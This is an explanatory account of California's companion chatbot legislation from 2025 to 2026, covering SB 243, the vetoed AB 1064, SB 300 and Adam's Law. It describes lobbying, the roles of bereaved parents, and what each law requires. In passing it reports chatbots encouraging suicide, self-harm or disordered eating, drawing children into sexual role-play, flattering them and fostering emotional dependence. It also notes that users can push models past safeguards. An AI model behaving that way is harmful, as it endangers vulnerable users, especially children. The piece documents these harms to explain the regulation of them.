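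The industry coalition used the same subject to show where the test became difficult to apply. Its opposition letter, reprinted by the California Legislature, described a user who asks a chatbot about healthy eating or losing weight. The answer would help most people, but someone with an eating disorder might take it as encouragement, and the chatbot would have no information about the disorder unless the user mentioned it. The coalition said the operator would be liable anyway. It also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, given the rule against putting a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy.

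The Santa example is fair, because a kind answer to that question does seem to break the rule as written. The dieting example is weaker, since a court could easily distinguish ordinary nutritional advice from encouragement of disordered eating. The coalition's more general point, that language models can produce almost any text if a user pushes them far enough, is harder to answer. The trade groups' August letter had noted that some users will foreseeably try, and the final bill had no exception for a company that had taken reasonable precautions. Read strictly, the bill required a guarantee that no developer could give, which made the industry's earlier warning about companies barring minors more credible. A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently and excluded deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, but the bill did not explicitly exclude them.

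AB 1064 also used the actual-knowledge standard that Haworth had criticised in SB 243, though only until the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, an operator would have had to treat a user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. This would have closed the loophole for a child who enters a false birthday, but adults would have had to go through some form of age check.

### Industry's preference and the lobbying

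CCIA had opposed both bills, but by late September its state policy manager, Aodhan Downey, was telling Lima-Strong that SB 243 took "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. Much of this shift came from amendments that had removed the audits, most of the reminders for adults and the rule on engagement. The main remaining complaints were the broad definition and private lawsuits. SB 243 had also become useful to the industry because Newsom could sign it instead of AB 1064.

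Lima-Strong reported that several trade groups had come to back the bill for that reason. But CCIA's published remark expresses a preference, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed the group as an opponent on 10 September. That list may have been out of date, since the same document quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation attacking the rewards rule, which Padilla had deleted six days earlier.

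The industry was also divided. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills. It said smaller companies could not afford the lawsuits SB 243 would allow. State filings that Lima-Strong reviewed show what the main groups spent on lobbying in the first half of 2025.

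| Group | Lobbying, January to June 2025 | Amended SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | Praised it | Opposed |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | Called it clearer, but still had concerns | Opposed |
| CCIA | $60,000 | Preferred it to AB 1064 | Opposed |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 | Withdrew support | Sponsored it |
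| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | Withdrew support | Supported |

The four industry groups together spent about five times as much as the two advocacy groups. These totals cover all the bills each group worked on and don't separate out spending on companion chatbots. They also stop in June, before the busiest weeks. Bauer-Kahan said she had never before had an opponent "hire new lobbyists to come on at the last minute".

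TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on digital ads against AB 1064. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics, over two dozen of which attacked AB 1064 as a threat to classrooms. Common Sense Media later said trade associations were spending "millions of dollars" against children's online safety laws. It gave no breakdown, and the published figures for these two bills are far smaller.

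Supporters of AB 1064 were also campaigning. Nearly 70 organisations had endorsed it by 22 September, more than double the number two weeks earlier, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had endorsed it too. Common Sense Media called AB 1064 the only one of the two bills "that actually protects children". Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, who each voted for the other's bill, said that Newsom did not have to choose between the bills and that the two laws could operate together.

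The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59–1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the amended version by 33–3 the next day. Five senators had opposed the bill in June, so the amendments lost it the support of advocacy groups but did not lose it votes. AB 1064 passed the Senate by 31–6, and the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes. Both bills then went to Newsom.

### What Garcia said about the changes

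Garcia has made no known public statement about the September amendments. In the signing-day release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she welcomed SB 243 without mentioning them. It is therefore unclear whether she accepted the changes or shared the objections of the groups that withdrew.

Her position on AB 1064 in those weeks is also undocumented. She had testified for the April version, and Common Sense Media cited her son's death in its campaign for the final version, but that was the group's argument, not a statement from her. Common Sense Media (2025) published highlights of a press conference for the bill on 26 September that did not quote her.

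On 6 October, 153 parents who had lost children to what they described as harm from social media or AI wrote to Newsom, urging him to sign AB 1064 and AB 56, a separate bill requiring warning labels on social media. Parents RISE!, a new movement of bereaved parents, organised the letter. Adam Raine's parents made their own appeal for AB 1064 the same day. Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety* (2025), which announced both appeals, does not list the signatories or mention Garcia, and no other record has surfaced to show whether she signed.

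## The signing, the veto and the law that followed, October 2025 to December 2026

Newsom announced on 13 October 2025 that he had signed SB 243. His statement did not mention AB 1064. According to CalMatters, CCIA had by then moved from opposing SB 243 to supporting it, saying that the amended bill would make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products". Newsom vetoed AB 1064 late the same day.

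### What Garcia said and what SB 243 requires

In the signing-day release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, Garcia said California had ensured that a companion chatbot would not "be able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide" or help anyone plan a suicide. She also said a law finally required companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts.

The last claim is fair, but the first overstates what the law requires. Under the final text from the California Legislature, an operator may not run a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include the crisis referral. The law states the protocol's purpose but sets no standard for how well it must work. If an operator's filter catches explicit statements but misses an indirect one, and the chatbot carries on in character,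 the operator can argue that it complied by maintaining a protocol. An injured user could reply that a protocol with such gaps is not one "for preventing" that content. No court is known to have settled the point.

Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue. The term means a concrete harm, which need not be physical. The remedies are the same as in the July 2025 version, including the minimum of $1,000 per violation. Proving that a violation caused a death would be hard, and raises the same doubts as Garcia's claim that a crisis protocol might have saved her son. The law gives no public official a specific power to enforce it, so enforcement depends mainly on people who have already been harmed.

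The rule on sexual content requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. It doesn't cover all of the sexual role-play that Garcia had complained about to legislators, because a chatbot can draw a child into it entirely in text without directly telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.

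Apart from the annual report, all of the law's duties began on 1 January 2026.

### The veto and the replies

In his veto message for AB 1064, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" and said he strongly supported its goal, but feared that it might unintentionally lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely and to check its output for bias and misinformation, which they could not do if the state kept them away from it. He promised to work with the Legislature on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

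Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress had been making much the same argument. It had some force because AB 1064 had no exception for companies that took reasonable precautions. But Newsom wrote of "conversational AI tools" in general, and the bill covered only some of them. A company could have turned off a chatbot's memory and unprompted emotional questions for minors and kept offering them its other features, because the chatbot would then have fallen outside the bill's definition.

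Newsom also overstated the requirements of SB 243, which he cited as evidence that the state had already responded to the danger. He wrote that it required operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, but it required only reasonable measures against some of that material.

Bauer-Kahan told Axios (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025) that her bill would still have allowed educational tools and "other safe beneficial uses". That is true of a maths tutoring chatbot that doesn't discuss a pupil's feelings, but less clearly true of ChatGPT, which her bill was drafted to cover. She offered to discuss changes with the administration, but Newsom's office did not respond when Axios asked what would satisfy him.

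Garcia was angrier in *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation*, from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. She said the other legislation Newsom had signed with the industry's support, evidently meaning SB 243, "does not do enough to protect our kids". She also accused him of siding with Big Tech over more than 150 families whose children, she said, had died after encouragement from companion AI. If she meant the 153 parents who had written to Newsom a week earlier, she misdescribed them, since they blamed social media as well as AI.

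James Steyer likewise blamed industry pressure in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). He said the group would strengthen the bill that autumn and try to pass it quickly in 2026. Garcia has made no known public comment on the veto.

### Three attempts to go further

Padilla acted first. On 5 January 2026, four days after SB 243 took effect, he amended another of his bills, SB 300, to close the gap on sexual content. The amended bill would have required operators to prevent such material, in text as well as images, instead of taking reasonable measures against it. It also replaced the phrase "knows is a minor" with "actual knowledge". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) notes that another California law treats a developer as having actual knowledge of a user's age once it receives an age signal from a phone's operating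 system or an app store. The new phrase would probably have made it harder for an operator to ignore that signal.

TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a single failure could make a company liable whatever safeguards it had used. In *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that if the risk of liability was that great, it raised serious questions about whether the products were safe for minors. This reply doesn't address the unfairness of treating careful and careless companies alike. SB 300 passed the Senate 38–0 on 26 January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026), but stalled in the Assembly, where a member moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). By then it was largely redundant, because SB 1119 was about to delete the subsection that SB 300 would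 have amended.

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI, the company Adam Raine's parents were suing, to propose a ballot measure that would have set comprehensive rules for chatbots. Child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations criticised both the measure and the decision to bypass the Legislature, and the two sponsors halted it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce also objected, arguing in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) that the Legislature was the place where everyone could take part.

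Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, still built on the measure's framework. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025) reported in December that Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce AB 1064, but she and Wicks ended up as joint authors of SB 1119. The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 64–4 on 31 August 2026, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 39–0. Newsom signed it as Adam's Law on 10 September.

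### What Adam's Law requires

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and its crisis protocol for all users. The new protections are for children under 18.

| Provision | Relation to the 2025 bills | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Determine users' ages, or protect everyone as a child | Replaces the actual-knowledge rule in SB 243 | 1 January 2027 |
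| Assess risks before release | Restores a duty from the April version of AB 1064 | 1 July 2027 |
| Notify a parent in some crises | New | 1 July 2027 |
| Limit time, notifications and memory by default | Goes beyond the engagement rule that SB 243 lost | 1 July 2027 |
| Take reasonable measures against harmful outputs | Adapts AB 1064's list, with a looser test | 1 July 2027 |
| Restrict the use and sale of children's data | Partly restores AB 1064's rule on training data | 1 July 2027 |
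| Submit to independent audits | Restores audits that SB 243 lost, for child safety only | By 1 January 2029, or 2032 for smaller companies |
| Face suits by injured children | Narrower than SB 243's right to sue | As each duty starts |

When someone downloads and opens an app, the operator must request a signal giving the user's age bracket. If the signal does not establish the user's age, the operator relies on the age check in California's 2024 law on addictive feeds. Operators can instead apply the protections for minors to every user (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A child can therefore no longer escape these protections just by typing a false birthday into the chatbot app, although the signal is only as accurate as the age information behind it.

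An operator can also exclude children, in which case most of the other duties do not apply and it only has to publish how it checks ages. So Adam's Law does not remove the incentive to exclude children that worried Newsom in AB 1064, though it makes admitting them much less risky.

**Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must test for physical, financial and severe emotional harm to children, among other things, and document what it did to reduce the risks. If it used only publicly available tests, it must explain why. Under Adam's Law, the operator keeps these assessments and publishes only a general description of its safety policy. They would have gone to a state board under the April 2025 version of AB 1064.

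Garcia had complained that nobody alerted her when her son talked of suicide. Adam's Law only partly addresses this. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify the parent, give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis helpline, or do both, so it can comply without telling the parent. The option to notify applies only if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the notice would not put the child in serious danger. Only when the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations must it notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

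An earlier draft went further and would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). When Newsom signed the final version, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators would have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the final text does not support so general a statement.

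By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Push notifications are off, and so is the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with a qualified exception for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. SB 243 had only suggested a break every three hours. Turning off memory weakens a feature that helps a chatbot sustain a relationship, so it is the closest the law comes to AB 1064's original aim of preventing attachment.

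The law lists 14 kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some come more or less directly from AB 1064, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating and discouraging a child from seeking help. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming to be human or conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or suggesting that the child needs to return often. Garcia told legislators that her son's chatbot had done several of these things.

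The phrase "reasonable measures" makes the list much easier to comply with than AB 1064 would have been. If a character sometimes praises a child for skipping meals despite careful testing and prompt fixes, its operator has a defence under Adam's Law that AB 1064 did not offer. The sycophancy rule is also more workable because it targets flattery out of proportion to the context, so a chatbot can give a seven-year-old a kind answer about Santa.

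The law bars operators from selling what they learn about a child through the chatbot and lets them use it only for limited purposes, such as providing or maintaining the service the child asked for. Garcia had objected to companies training models on what children confide. The law does not mention training by name, and whether it counts as "maintaining" a service is open to argument.

An independent auditor must check operators' compliance every two years, starting by 2029. The full reports are confidential, but operators must publish a brief summary, and the Attorney General can obtain a report for cause. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which may include the makers of many specialised companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Garcia had singled out third-party audits for praise in April 2025.

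A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and measures against harmful outputs. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and the law sets no $1,000 minimum award. Only public prosecutors can enforce the other duties, with penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. AB 1064 would have allowed $25,000 per violation, Newsday reported. Successive drafts in CalMatters (2026) show that legislators also dropped punitive damages and a general duty to protect minors from unreasonable risk. A child harmed in a way the law does not list may therefore have no claim under it.

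### A gap in early 2027

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors: the notice that the chatbot is artificial, the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexual content. The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027 because the law sets no later date for it. The stronger replacements begin only on 1 July, so for six months neither law will impose those duties. The crisis protocol will still apply, as will the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Companies preparing for July have little reason to remove protections they already have, so the practical effect may be small, but a child harmed during those months would have fewer grounds to sue.

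### Support and remaining objections

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher. OpenAI had co-sponsored the framework that the law grew out of, so its support is less surprising than it would have been in 2025. Mothers Against Media Addiction, which had withdrawn its support for SB 243, supported SB 1119 at the bill's July hearing.

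The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded objections from industry groups and from advocates who wanted a stronger bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition found the bill too prescriptive, TechNet complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said that start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. The August amendments partly addressed the last two complaints by deleting the overlapping duties and exempting smaller companies from early audits. The Children's Advocacy Institute, Parent Collective and Oakland Privacy would support the bill only if legislators strengthened it, but the final text weakened parental notice and private remedies.

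### Garcia's part in the 2026 bills

Maria Raine, Adam's mother, was the parent who campaigned in Sacramento in 2026. She joined the legislators at a press conference in April to call for SB 1119 and AB 2023, and testified at a hearing (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026). Her complaint closely resembled Garcia's. Wolffe reported in The Sacramento Bee that she said ChatGPT knew her son was suicidal, yet "no one was notified". She and her husband later called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, which does not mention Garcia.

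Garcia is not known to have testified or made a statement for any of the 2026 bills. Legislators kept citing her son's case, which the Assembly Committee on Judiciary described again in its June analysis of SB 1119. She is also not known to have commented publicly on SB 243 since the day Newsom signed it, so it is unclear whether she still thinks the law does what she said it would.

### SB 243 in force

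No public evidence yet shows how well operators comply with SB 243. No lawsuit under its private right of action, court ruling or official review is publicly known from the law's first 11 months. In July 2026, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 243 had not been "fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". They were arguing against SB 300, but nothing on record contradicts them. The first official figures should come from the annual reports that begin in July 2027.
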